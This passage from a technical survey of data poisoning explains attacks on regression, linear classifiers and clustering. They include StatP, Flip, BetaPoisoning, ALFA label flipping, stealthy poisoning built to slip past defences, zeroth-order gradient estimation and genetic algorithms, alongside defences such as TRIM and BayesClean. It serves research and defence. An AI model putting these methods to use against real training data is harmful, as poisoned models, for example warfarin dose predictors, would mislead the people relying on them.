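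In the worked example, the range is 0 to 3, and the clean $x$ values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A draw rounds to $x = 3$ about 69% of the time. The clean line predicts 3 at that point, so the attacker sets $y = 0$, which gives the true optimum, (3,0). The other 31% of draws give (0,3), which does nothing. Searching the 16-point grid found the same optimum but required 16 fits, while StatP needs no refitting.

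StatP is more a sampling rule than a search, because the attacker never compares different sets of poisoned samples. Each query needs only a single prediction, as in an evasion attack. The attacker needs access to a trained model before planting the poison, which is easy to get for a public service that retrains regularly but much harder for an unreleased model.

Jagielski and colleagues tested both attacks on datasets of warfarin doses, peer-to-peer loans and house prices, using 1,400 records from each and poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. They measured damage by mean squared error (MSE) on clean test data. OptP usually did more damage, raising MSE to as much as 155.7 times that of the clean model. StatP matched it on two of the three datasets against ridge regression, and beat it by 11% on the loan data against LASSO. Ridge and LASSO are linear regression with different penalties on large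 weights. It is less clear how StatP compares with an older gradient attack they adapted as a baseline, because they generally rank StatP below it in the text but above it in the figure captions.

StatP was thousands of times faster than OptP, even though OptP ran in parallel on 32-core machines. On the house data, OptP took 337 seconds against ridge and 408 against LASSO, while StatP generated the same number of points in about a tenth of a second. On the loan data, OptP took 160 seconds against LASSO, and StatP took about a hundredth of a second.

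Some of OptP's strength also came from choices that need no derivative. The baseline attack starts from copies of random training points and replaces each response $y$ with $1-y$. Rounding $1-y$ to 0 or 1 before the ascent begins, with no other change, raised the MSE for LASSO on the house data from 0.054 to 0.172 at a 20% poisoning rate. The best configuration, which also optimised the responses and measured damage on separate validation data, reached 0.369. OptP is the best of several configurations for each model and dataset, so an attacker would have to run them all, and the total running time would be the sum of theirs.

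StatP did not depend much on having the victim's own data. When Jagielski and colleagues estimated the distribution from a substitute sample, the resulting MSE stayed within about 11% of the original.

### TRIM

The same work introduced a defence, TRIM, which exploits the fact that a damaging point usually fits the clean data badly. Suppose the training set holds $n$ clean points and $m$ poisoned ones. TRIM looks for the $n$ points that a single model can fit best:

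$$\min_{\theta,\; I} \; \mathcal{L}(D_I, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

Here $I$ is the subset to keep and $D_I$ is the data in it. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the defender starts from a random subset of $n$ points and fits the model to it. The defender then keeps the $n$ points with the smallest errors under that model and refits, repeating these two steps until the loss stops falling. In the tests this took at most a few dozen rounds.

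Against the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, while older robust methods sometimes did worse than no defence. It took 0.02 seconds on the house data. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary least squares, the best solution of the problem above fits at least $n - m$ of the clean points with an MSE at most $n/(n-m)$ times the clean model's, whatever the attacker does. With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, that factor is 1.25.

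The guarantee covers only the best solution, which TRIM may not find. In the worked example, the poisoned point (3,0) is added to the clean points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and TRIM is correctly set to keep three of the four points. Three of the four possible starting subsets lead to the clean slope of 1. The fourth, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,0), gives a slope of $5/14 \approx 0.36$. The point with the largest error under that line is (3,3), at 1.93, so TRIM discards it, keeps the poison and stops. This is worse than the undefended slope of 0.61. Restarting from several subsets and keeping the result with the lowest loss would fix this case with little extra computation.

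The other weakness is that TRIM has to know $m$, and Jagielski and colleagues supplied the true number.

### Flip, and why corners fail on curved models

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, repeated the tests much more broadly, on 26 datasets. They used four linear models and three non-linear ones: a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression. StatP still harmed the linear models but had almost no effect on the others. At 10% poison the neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. (They call this figure an MSE, but its size fits the mean absolute error that their supplement uses.)

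Linear models are more vulnerable because they have only a few parameters, so a bad point in one corner of the feature space tilts the whole fitted line or surface. A flexible model can bend near the corner to fit the poison without changing its predictions elsewhere. This does little harm because real data seldom appear in the corners. In a unit cube with eight features, a corner is 1.41 from the centre, while a point drawn uniformly at random is typically about 0.8 away, and real data are usually more concentrated than that.

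To harm a flexible model, a poisoned sample must contradict the clean data in a place where clean data exist. Müller and colleagues' own attack, Flip, does this by keeping real features and changing only the response. The attacker needs a substitute dataset from the same domain and the permitted range of responses, from $\gamma_{min}$ to $\gamma_{max}$. Each point $i$ in the substitute data receives the score

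$$\Delta_i = \max(y_i - \gamma_{min},\; \gamma_{max} - y_i)$$

which is the furthest that its response could move. The attacker takes the highest-scoring points, as many as the budget allows, and moves each response to the far end of the range. In the worked example the three clean points score 2, 2 and 3. With a budget of one, the attacker picks (3,3) and changes it to (3,0), so Flip finds the optimum too, and without querying or fitting any model.

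Unlike StatP, Flip scores candidates and keeps the best, but each evaluation takes only two subtractions and a comparison. The score ignores the features, so a point with an extreme response and ordinary features ranks as high as one with the same response and extreme features, although the second would usually tilt a linear model more.

Müller and colleagues found that Flip consistently beat StatP when they averaged over all seven models. Adding 4% poison roughly doubled the MSE of most models, except support vector regression and Huber regression, whose loss functions give less weight to large errors. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median model's mean absolute error from 8.49 to 11.07. It also cut by 21% the number of patients whose predicted dose was acceptable, meaning within 20% of the correct dose. The dataset came from 59 contributors, so 2% is about what an average one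 supplied. Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, so using this standard model would have stopped the attack on this task. Müller and colleagues compared Flip only with StatP, so they did not test how much more damage a hypergradient attack could do to the non-linear models.

They also tested how TRIM behaves when the defender has to guess the poisoning rate. If the guess is too low, poison stays in the data. If it is too high, TRIM discards clean points that the model needs. Their remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM over a small grid of assumed rates and picks the first one at which the training loss has stopped dropping sharply, because the last badly fitting poison should be gone by then. With iTrim, the median error on the poisoned warfarin data was 8.51, almost the same as with clean data. A run took 1.6 minutes on average. The method relies on a visible kink in the loss curve, and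 Flip produces a very clear one because its responses are extreme.

### The crowded middle of a class

Corner points suit attacks on linear regression, but BetaPoisoning, a heuristic attack on linear classifiers, does nearly the opposite and places a wrongly labelled point where the examples of a class are densest. A linear classifier divides its inputs with a flat boundary, which can't separate points with different labels in the same spot. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) presented the attack in *The Hammer and the Nut*, where they asked whether an attacker needs to solve the bilevel problem (the hammer) to poison such simple models (the nut).

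To poison class $y_t$, the attacker collects $m$ examples $x_i$ of it and maximises an estimate of their density at the poisoned sample $x_p$:

$$P(x_p \mid y_t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_p - x_i\|^2}{h}\right)$$

The width $h$ is the average distance between pairs of examples. The sum is large when $x_p$ has many close neighbours. It does not depend on the victim's parameters or training, so the attacker needs neither the training set nor retraining.

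Cinà and colleagues also reduced the number of unknowns. Instead of choosing every pixel, the attacker picks $k$ random examples of the class, called prototypes, and builds the poisoned sample as a weighted sum of them:

$$x_p = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i x_i$$

Only the weights $\beta_i$ are left to choose. Fifteen prototypes were enough for digit images, which have 784 pixels, and 30 worked best for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values.

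BetaPoisoning is not a gradient-free search, because it differentiates its own objective, though it avoids the hypergradient. At each step the attacker computes the derivative of the density with respect to the weights and adjusts them to increase the density, stopping when it changes by less than 0.00001. A gradient-free version would be easy to make. With 15 weights, an attacker could estimate the slopes from 16 evaluations, each a pass over a few hundred images, or optimize the weights with any of the search methods listed earlier. Cinà and colleagues had no reason to do so, because the exact derivative takes so little compute.

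They compared it with two bilevel attacks that had full knowledge of the victim. One targeted support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes, and the other targeted logistic regression. Each task had two classes, with 400 training images for digits and 300 for CIFAR-10. In the timing tests, poisoned samples made up 20% of the training set. The ranges below cover two pairs of classes and two regularisation strengths.

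| Victim | Images | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | digits | 123–168 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression | digits | 261–460 s | 11 s |
| SVM | CIFAR-10 | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

BetaPoisoning was about six times faster in the closest case and over 2,600 times faster in the most extreme. Cinà and colleagues report that it reduced test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when the victim was only weakly regularised. A decent rule can match a bilevel attack by gradient ascent because the attack finds only a local peak and places points one after another, even though their own illustration puts the bilevel optimum far from the densest region. The evidence covers linear classifiers on small training sets, and Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers to later work.

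### Choosing which labels to flip

Sometimes an attacker can change labels but not features, like a dishonest worker on a labelling platform. With two classes, the only question is which labels to flip. There are

$$\binom{100}{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

ways to choose 10 labels out of 100. If training and testing a model took a thousandth of a second, trying them all would take about 550 years.

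Choosing the flips greedily, one at a time, as with the five poisoned points of the worked example, takes much less computation. Ten rounds take $100 + 99 + \dots + 91 = 955$ evaluations, or about a second at the same speed. This method is gradient-free and works on any victim that the attacker can retrain, but here too it can miss combinations. Suppose a classifier labels an input by majority vote among its three nearest training points, and all three have the correct label. No single flip changes the vote, so a greedy attacker who scores each flip by accuracy has no reason to choose any of them, although two flips would reverse the result.

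For logistic regression an attacker can rank the flips without retraining for each one. With labels 0 and 1, flipping $y_i$ changes the slope of the summed training loss by $(2y_i - 1)x_i$. One step of Newton's method then predicts how far the parameters will move, and the resulting change in the attacker's loss $L$ is approximately

$$(1 - 2y_i)\; x_i^\top H^{-1} \nabla_w L$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training objective. The attacker solves one linear system for $H^{-1} \nabla_w L$, after which each of the 100 scores is a single dot product, and refits the model after every accepted flip. Ten flips take about ten fits instead of 955. In exchange, the attacker must know the training data, the labels and the regularisation, or have good substitutes for them. The shortcut also brings back derivatives of the attacker's objective, so it is greedy but not gradient-free.

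Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the true optimum for 20 flips among 300 labels, which means checking over $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. They also argued against ranking flips by the current classifier alone, because each flip can change the classifier. Their method, ALFA, replaces the bilevel problem with the easier one of finding a set of labels that the original classifier $f_S$ fits badly and a new classifier $f$ fits well. If such a set exists, training on it will move the classifier away from the original.

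To write this down, they list every training example twice, once with each label, and give each copy a weight $q_i$ of 0 or 1 that marks whether it is in the poisoned set:

$$\min_{q,\, f} \;\; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{2n} q_i \big[ V(y_i, f(x_i)) - V(y_i, f_S(x_i)) \big] + \|f\|^2$$

$V$ is the SVM's loss on one example, $\gamma$ sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping the classifier simple, and $\|f\|^2$ is the usual SVM penalty. The weights on the two copies of each example must add up to 1, and the total cost of the flips must stay within the budget. The problem is hard because each weight must be either 0 or 1, so Xiao and colleagues let the weights take any value in between. They then alternate between finding $f$ with the weights fixed, which is ordinary SVM training on weighted examples, and finding the weights with $f$ fixed, which is a linear program. If every flip costs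 the same, the linear program's solution is to flip the labels with the largest gain. No step raises the objective. After 5 to 10 rounds, they flip the labels with the highest weights, up to the budget.

For 300 examples this took about 3 seconds. Like BetaPoisoning, ALFA does not use the hypergradient, but it is not a gradient-free search because its solvers exploit the formula for the SVM's loss. The attacker must know the whole training set and the SVM's settings. ALFA is not guaranteed to find the best set of flips, and nobody knows how close it came because the month-long run was abandoned.

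Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simple rules: flipping labels at random, flipping those nearest to the boundary and flipping those furthest from it. These are the test errors, in per cent, after flipping 20 labels among 100 artificial training examples. With an RBF kernel, the SVM's boundary can curve.

| Data | SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
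| Linear pattern | linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Linear pattern | RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabolic pattern | linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabolic pattern | RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

Random flips did little, so a model's tolerance of ordinary labelling mistakes is weak evidence that it will tolerate deliberately chosen ones. The furthest-first rule is the most similar to Flip, since both score each point once and ignore how the flips interact. It did fairly well in two of the four cases but poorly on the parabolic pattern with the RBF kernel, where ALFA caused three times as much error. On many of ten real datasets, ALFA raised the RBF classifier's error to about 50%, no better than guessing, by flipping 20 of 200 labels.

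### Poison that fits in

Most of these attacks, whether they use corners, flipped responses or labels far from the boundary, create points that the clean model fits badly. TRIM depends on that. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, from January 2026, drops the assumption that the attacker wants only maximum damage. Its attacker maximises

$$\alpha\, L(D_{val}, \hat w) - (1-\alpha)\, R$$

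where $L$ is the validation loss, $R$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the attacker cares about damage. Both terms are rescaled to comparable sizes. To define $R$, the researchers shift the clean regression line up and down by $\sigma$, the typical error of the clean data, and multiply the poison's losses against the two shifted lines. For a single poisoned point at vertical distance $r$ from the clean line, this works out as

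$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

The risk is zero at $r = \pm\sigma$ and grows with the fourth power of $r$ when $|r|$ is large. An attacker who lowers the risk therefore moves the poisoned points towards the clean line, until they are about as far from it as an ordinary noisy observation.

Each stealthy point does less damage. Suppose the clean data in the worked example had noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ and still gave a slope of 1. One corner point at (3,0) lowers the slope by 0.39. A stealthy point at (3, 2.7) lowers it by 0.039, ten of them lower it by 0.087, and no number of them can lower it by more than 0.1. A stealthy attacker therefore needs many points to get close to that limit. The researchers consider high poisoning rates realistic when the data come from sensors, because many identical devices share the same flaw. They test rates of up to 45%.

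According to the 2026 work, defences that reject extreme values can detect StatP and similar corner-seeking attacks, so StatP's reported damage is the damage to an unprotected model. The results for TRIM are more mixed. In an artificial example where the attacker only limited how extreme the poisoned values could be, TRIM rejected several clean points and none of the poisoned ones, and the final line was further from the truth than with no defence. In another, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points and still began to fail at a poisoning rate of about 24%. By then the poison had pulled the line so far that clean points had errors as large as those of the poisoned points, much as in the unlucky start above.

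On real data, most of the defences made the model worse than using no defence when the attack put nearly all its weight on stealth ($\alpha = 0.1$), both for linear regression and for small neural networks. But the researchers set the defences that need a rejection count to discard 40% of the training data, whatever the true poisoning rate. Müller and colleagues had already shown that TRIM harms the model when the assumed poisoning rate is too high, so some of the damage at low poisoning rates probably comes from this setting rather than the attack. The researchers did not test iTrim, which might also have done poorly, since poison that fits almost as well as clean data leaves no sharp kink in the loss.

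The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, needs no guess. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates its own uncertainty, and rejects points that lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and was only competitive with them below that.

The stealthy attack uses hypergradients and full knowledge of the training data and the model, though not of the defence. But its detection-risk term depends only on the poisoned points and a fit to clean data, so a gradient-free attacker could add it to the fitness function with almost no extra computation.

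## Estimating the gradient from function values

The attacks on linear models used algebra to work out in advance which way to push a poisoned sample. Without such algebra, an attacker can still estimate a slope by moving the poison a little and comparing the scores before and after. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only function values. The attacker uses the scores to imitate gradient ascent rather than to pick the best of several candidates. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to poisoning and proved how fast it converges.

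### The random-direction estimator

Let $h$ be the function whose slope the attacker wants and $d$ the number of unknowns. The attacker draws a random direction $u$ of length 1, chooses a small step $\mu$, and computes

$$\hat\nabla h(x) = \frac{d}{\mu}\,\big[h(x + \mu u) - h(x)\big]\,u$$

The bracket divided by $\mu$ is the slope along $u$. The factor $d$ is needed because this slope times $u$ is, on average, $1/d$ of the gradient. Liu and colleagues average the estimate over $q$ directions, and over $b$ training samples when $h$ is a loss on data.

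Take $h(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, whose gradient is (3,4) everywhere and has length 5. Four possible draws give these estimates:

| Direction | Slope along it | Estimate | Distance from (3,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | (6, 0) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 8) | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (6, 8) | 5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | 5 |

Every estimate has an error as long as the gradient itself. In two dimensions this holds for any direction $u$, because the error is the mirror image of the gradient across the line of $u$. The first two estimates average to exactly (3,4), but only because their directions are perpendicular, which random directions seldom are. With $q$ independent directions, the root-mean-square error of the average is $5/\sqrt{q}$, which is 2.5 for four directions, 1 for 25 and 0.5 for 100.

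With $d$ unknowns and $q$ random directions, the typical error is $\sqrt{(d-1)/q}$ times the length of the gradient. Each estimate takes $q + 1$ evaluations, since all directions share the value $h(x)$. To reduce the error to a tenth of the gradient's length, an attacker needs 100 directions for two unknowns, 9,900 for 100 unknowns and 78,300 for a digit image of 784 pixels. For the image, changing one pixel at a time would take about a hundredth as many evaluations. Random directions are therefore a poor way to get an accurate gradient, but they let the attacker take a rough step after a few evaluations, and the errors of many small steps partly cancel.

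On average, the estimator gives the gradient of a version of $h$ smoothed over a ball of radius $\mu$, so a large $\mu$ hides detail, while a small $\mu$ magnifies noise in the scores. With $d = 100$ and $\mu = 0.01$, an error of 0.001 in the difference between two scores becomes an error of 10 in the estimate. Liu and colleagues reduce this error by computing both losses on the same training samples.

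Following an estimated gradient also leads to the same peaks as following the true one. In the worked example with three clean points, an attacker starting at (1,2) and taking small estimated steps would most likely still end up at the weaker peak.

### Attacker and learner in alternation

If every score required retraining, one step with five directions would take six training runs. Liu and colleagues avoid this by never finishing the training. They let the poison and the model change together, in a problem where both sides share one loss:

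$$\max_{\|x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{w} \; g(x, w), \qquad g(x,w) = F_{tr}(x, w) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Here $x$ is a single list of shifts that the attacker adds to the features of every poisoned sample, and no shift may exceed $\epsilon$ in size. $F_{tr}$ is the training loss and $w$ is the model's parameters. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Holding $w$ fixed, estimate the slope of $g$ with respect to $x$ and move $x$ uphill by $\alpha$ times the estimate.
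2. Project $x$ back into the permitted set. For this limit, that means clipping every shift to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. At the new $x$, move $w$ downhill by $\beta$ times the slope of $g$ with respect to $w$, and project it into its own permitted set.

Each evaluation now only computes the loss on a few samples at fixed parameters. The search makes far more evaluations, but each takes a tiny fraction of the time of a training run.

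Liu and colleagues call the problem one-sided when only the attacker's side is a black box, so the learner's step uses the true gradient. They tested this version on evasion, searching for one perturbation that fools two image classifiers at once. The inner problem in that test only sets the weight of each classifier and image class. They treat poisoning as two-sided, so the learner's step also uses an estimated gradient.

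In their preprint, the attacker knows neither the training objective nor the clean data. In the published version, the attacker knows that the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, but not that the classifier is a logistic regression. Both versions require the attacker to query the training loss at parameters it chooses. A real victim has no reason to answer such queries. It trains its own model and at most reveals how the finished model behaves. In practice, the method suits an attacker who has a surrogate model and can get its loss but not its gradients.

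### The convergence theorem

The proof assumes that the training loss $g$ is differentiable, with gradients that are bounded and change at a limited rate, and that the permitted sets are convex and bounded. Most importantly, $g$ must be strongly convex in $w$, meaning that its curvature is at least some $\gamma > 0$ in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets this condition, but neural networks do not. The loss of a decision tree is not even differentiable, so the theorem does not cover learners that have no useful derivative.

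The quantity $G$ measures progress. It is the distance that one projected step with the true gradients would move $x$ and $w$, divided by the step sizes. $G$ is zero at a stationary point, where neither side can gain to first order by a small move. Because the learner's objective is strongly convex, $w$ is then optimal for the current poison. The attacker's guarantee is much weaker, since a stationary point may be a poor local maximum or not a maximum at all.

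For the one-sided problem, Liu and colleagues prove that an iterate drawn at random from a run of $T$ iterations satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{c}{\zeta}\left( \frac{P_1 - f^* - \nu R^2}{T} + \alpha \sigma_x^2 + L_x \mu^2 \right)$$

where $c$ and $\zeta$ depend on the step sizes and the curvature of the loss. The numerator of the first term depends on how far the starting point is from the best possible value and on the size $R$ of the permitted sets. This is the error from stopping early, and it shrinks as $T$ grows. The last term is the price of blurring the function, which a small $\mu$ makes negligible.

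The middle term comes from the noise in the estimates. Its variance is at most

$$\sigma_x^2 = \frac{2\eta^2}{b} + \frac{4d\eta^2 + \mu^2 L_x^2 d^2}{q}$$

where $\eta$ limits the size of the gradients. The first fraction is the error from using $b$ training samples instead of all of them, and the second is the error from using $q$ random directions. Neither depends on $T$. With a small enough $\mu$ the whole bound is of order $1/T + 1/b + d/q$, so a longer run only brings the search to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and to shrink that neighbourhood the attacker has to pay for more evaluations per step. Smaller steps do not help in this bound, because $c$ grows as $\alpha$ shrinks.

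The two-sided problem has the same rate, with an extra noise term for the learner's estimates. It also needs a much smaller $\mu$, at most $1/(d\sqrt{T})$, which makes the search more sensitive to noisy scores.

### The poisoning experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 artificial samples with 100 features each, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Apart from a little noise, the label depended on whether the features added up to more than zero. They trained logistic regression on 700 samples and tested it on the other 300. The attacker could shift every feature of 105 training samples (15%) by up to $\epsilon = 2$.

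The zeroth-order attack lowered test accuracy from 94% to below 70%, averaged over ten runs. A first-order attack, which used true gradients in both steps, did about as well. Five random directions per estimate were enough to come close to the first-order attack, although the error levelled off at a higher value, as the theorem predicts. Within 500 seconds, the zeroth-order attack also lowered accuracy much further than STABLEOPT, a form of Bayesian optimisation that fits a statistical model to all earlier scores and uses it to choose the next candidate.

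Liu and colleagues do not report a total number of queries, but it follows from their settings of $b = 100$, $q = 5$ and $T = 50{,}000$. Each estimate needs the loss at six points on 100 samples, and each iteration needs two estimates, so the run takes

$$50{,}000 \times 2 \times 6 \times 100 = 60 \text{ million}$$

single-sample losses. That is about 86,000 passes over the training set. If one logistic regression takes 100 passes to train, the same computation would pay for about 860 training runs. An attacker who retrained for every score and measured one feature at a time would need 101 runs per gradient, and could take only eight steps. Alternating the two sides is clearly much cheaper. The first-order attack is cheaper still, with two gradients per iteration in place of twelve loss values on the same number of samples.

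The theorem explains little of this success. With $d = 100$ and $q = 5$, the term $d/q$ is already 20 before any constants, so the bound allows very large errors. The two-sided proof also requires $\beta$ to be less than $\gamma/8$. The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.001$, guarantees only $\gamma = 0.002$, so $\beta$ would have to be below 0.00025. The experiment used $\beta = 0.05$, which is almost certainly outside the range the theorem covers.

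There are also two reasons to discount the damage. First, a shift of 2 is two standard deviations of a feature. If the attack used the full limit on all 100 features, a poisoned sample would typically lie about 22 units from the centre of the data, against 10 for a clean one, and a simple outlier check would find it. Second, the preprint's appendix defines $F_{tr}$ as the average loss on the poisoned samples plus the average loss on the clean ones, so the 105 poisoned samples count as much as the 595 clean ones, and each has nearly six times its normal weight. If the victim was trained with the same formula, the 15% figure understates the attacker's influence. This might also explain why even 5% poison lowered accuracy considerably.

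A stronger penalty ($\lambda = 1$) improved the victim's accuracy on poisoned data, but its accuracy without any poison dropped below 90%.

### One loss or two

In a min-max problem the attacker tries to raise exactly what the learner tries to lower. The bilevel problem gives the attacker a separate objective, usually the loss on clean validation data. The difference can be fatal to the attack, as the three clean points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) show. After the line is refitted, the total squared training error, including that of the poisoned point $(x, y)$, is

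$$\min_w\, g = \frac{14\,(y - x)^2}{14 + x^2}$$

At (3,0), the point that does the most damage, this equals 5.48. At (0,3) it equals 9, the highest value in the square, so a min-max attacker would choose (0,3). But a point at $x = 0$ leaves the slope at exactly 1. The value is high because the model cannot fit the planted point, and the attacker mistakes the error on that point for damage.

The second term of the hypergradient describes how the model responds to the poison, and it contains the factor $\nabla_w L$. When the attacker's loss is the training loss, this factor is zero at the end of training, so the whole term disappears, including the inverse Hessian. That leaves only the direct term $\nabla_x L$, which is easy to estimate but usually zero in a bilevel attack.

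The two objectives are still connected. Without the penalty, the training loss is the sum of the losses on clean and poisoned samples, neither of which is negative. A low min-max value therefore means that the model still fits its clean training data well, but a high value does not show whether the poisoning damaged the model. The min-max problem is thus more useful to a defender who wants a worst-case limit than to an attacker.

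An attack also doesn't need a high training loss to do damage. The error-minimising noise that Wu and colleagues compared with their one-pixel search ruins a model by making the training loss low, and a backdoor attacker also wants the victim to fit the poisoned samples well. The min-max form suits only some availability attacks.

The simpler objective probably worked for Liu and colleagues partly because they used logistic regression. Their model has no constant term, so a sample whose features are all zero has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ whatever the parameters are. To get a higher loss, the attacker must put samples on the wrong side of the boundary, where they pull on the parameters. The useless corner of the least-squares example has no real equivalent here. How much damage the attack lost by using the simpler objective is unknown, because the first-order attack in the comparison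 used the same min-max objective. The comparison measures only the effect of estimating the gradients.

### Zeroth-order bilevel methods

Aghasi, Kwon and Ghadimi (2025), in *Optimal Zeroth-Order Bilevel Optimization*, keep the outer and inner losses separate and assume that both are available only as noisy function values. In poisoning, the outer loss would be the attacker's validation loss and the inner loss would be the learner's training loss. Their first method also estimates the Hessian from function values, and needs on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here $d$ is the total number of outer and inner unknowns, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted average squared length of the hypergradient. Their second method uses a penalty instead of the Hessian and needs only on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations.

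With 100 shifts and 100 parameters, $d$ is 200 and $d^3$ is 8 million. With a digit image and the 450,000-parameter network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked, $d^3$ is about $9 \times 10^{16}$. Even the linear rate starts at about 450,000 evaluations, before multiplying by the constants and dividing by $\varepsilon^2$. The model's parameters count toward $d$ because these methods also train the model using function values.

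*ZOBA* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) removes the inner loops that earlier methods used for training and for the inverse Hessian. The algorithm keeps running estimates of the trained parameters, the product of the inverse Hessian with a vector, and the outer variable, and moves all three by one estimated step per iteration. Each step uses slightly outdated values of the others, so that several estimates can share the same function values and be calculated in parallel. A variant without an explicit Hessian matches the linear rate of Aghasi and colleagues.

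Optimizing the right objective takes surprisingly few function values per iteration. With five directions and one sample per estimate, the main algorithm of Rando and Vaiter needs 32 and the variant needs 33, compared with 12 for the two-sided min-max method. The methods may need different numbers of iterations.

In *Stochastic Regret Guarantees for Online Zeroth- and First-Order Bilevel Optimization*, Nazari, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025) study losses that change from round to round, as a victim's would if it kept receiving data. They bound the regret, defined here as the total squared length of the projected hypergradient over all rounds. The average regret per round goes to zero only if the losses change slowly enough, and one part of the bound grows with the number of unknowns to the power 1.5.

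In theory, these methods close the gap between the min-max and bilevel problems for strongly convex learners, but not for neural networks, because all three analyses assume that the inner problem is strongly convex or nearly so. Rando and Vaiter's experiments and the main black-box experiment of Nazari and colleagues also attacked trained models rather than poisoning training data. Rando and Vaiter looked for the smallest single perturbation that fools a model on many inputs. Nazari and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits while keeping the classifiers' parameters fixed. The perturbation was the inner variable, and the strength of the penalty on each pixel was the outer one.

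A poisoner with an ordinary surrogate could more simply train it with true gradients and estimate only the outer gradient. According to Aghasi and colleagues, earlier work used this approach for bilevel problems but did not analyze its convergence. In poisoning, it would require $q + 1$ training runs per step, repeated training that Liu and colleagues avoided by sharing one loss.

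## Genetic algorithms against clustering

The convergence proofs for estimated gradients assume a loss that changes smoothly with the data, which attacks on clustering seldom have. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups of similar items, and analysts use it to find new families of malware or spot fraudulent payments. An attacker may want the algorithm to merge two groups or put certain items in the wrong group. Clustering usually has no separate test stage, so the algorithm groups the poisoned samples together with the rest of the data.

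### Why there is no slope to follow

A clustering algorithm might link any two points that are at most 2 apart and treat each connected chain as a cluster. Given eight points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and at 7, 8, 9, 10, it finds two clusters of four. If an attacker moves the point at 3 to anywhere up to 4, the clusters stay the same. Between 4 and 5, the point is too far from the others to link to any of them, so it forms its own cluster. At 5, it joins the right-hand cluster.

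Any score that depends only on the grouping is flat except for sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. The random-direction estimator also returns zero unless its step crosses a jump.

Many clustering algorithms have no training loss either. The linking rule is just a procedure, so the bilevel problem has no inner minimum from which to derive a hypergradient. K-means does have a loss, the total squared distance from the points to their centres. It lowers this loss by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. The centres shift smoothly when a point moves a little, but the assignments still change only in jumps.

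Early attacks each exploited the inner workings of one known clustering algorithm. In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) used a genetic algorithm so that their attack would not require knowledge of the clustering algorithm.

### One generation by hand

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from them. In the example, suppose the attacker controls the points at 1, 2 and 3 and can shift each by at most 2. Each candidate is a noise vector of three shifts, one for each point.

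To score a candidate, the attacker compares the groupings before and after the shift. Eight points form 28 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. The attacker then adds a penalty of 0.02 times the number of altered points times the largest shift. Lower scores are better, and changing nothing scores 1.

| Candidate | Left-hand points after the shift | Pairs treated alike | Score | Chance of selection |
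|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0, 2) | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 21 of 28 | 0.79 | 39.6% |
| B = (1, 1, 0) | 0, 2, 3, 3 | 28 of 28 | 1.04 | 30.8% |
| C = (2, 0, −2) | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 28 of 28 | 1.08 | 29.6% |

One generation goes like this:

1. **Selection.** The attacker draws parents at random and favours good scores. The chances in the table are proportional to $e^{-\text{score}}$. Suppose the draw gives A and B.
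2. **Crossover.** The child takes each entry from one parent or the other at random. With two entries from B and the last from A, it is (1, 1, 2).
3. **Mutation.** Each entry has a small chance of a random change. Here the change resets the first entry to zero, which leaves (0, 1, 2).
4. **Evaluation.** The left-hand points are now at 0, 1, 3 and 5. No gap between there and 7 exceeds 2, so all eight points form one cluster. The two groupings agree on only 12 of the 28 pairs, and the score is 0.51.
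5. **Survival.** If the population has room for three, the attacker keeps the child, A and B, and drops C. Always keeping the best candidates is called elitism. Without it, a good candidate can disappear by chance.

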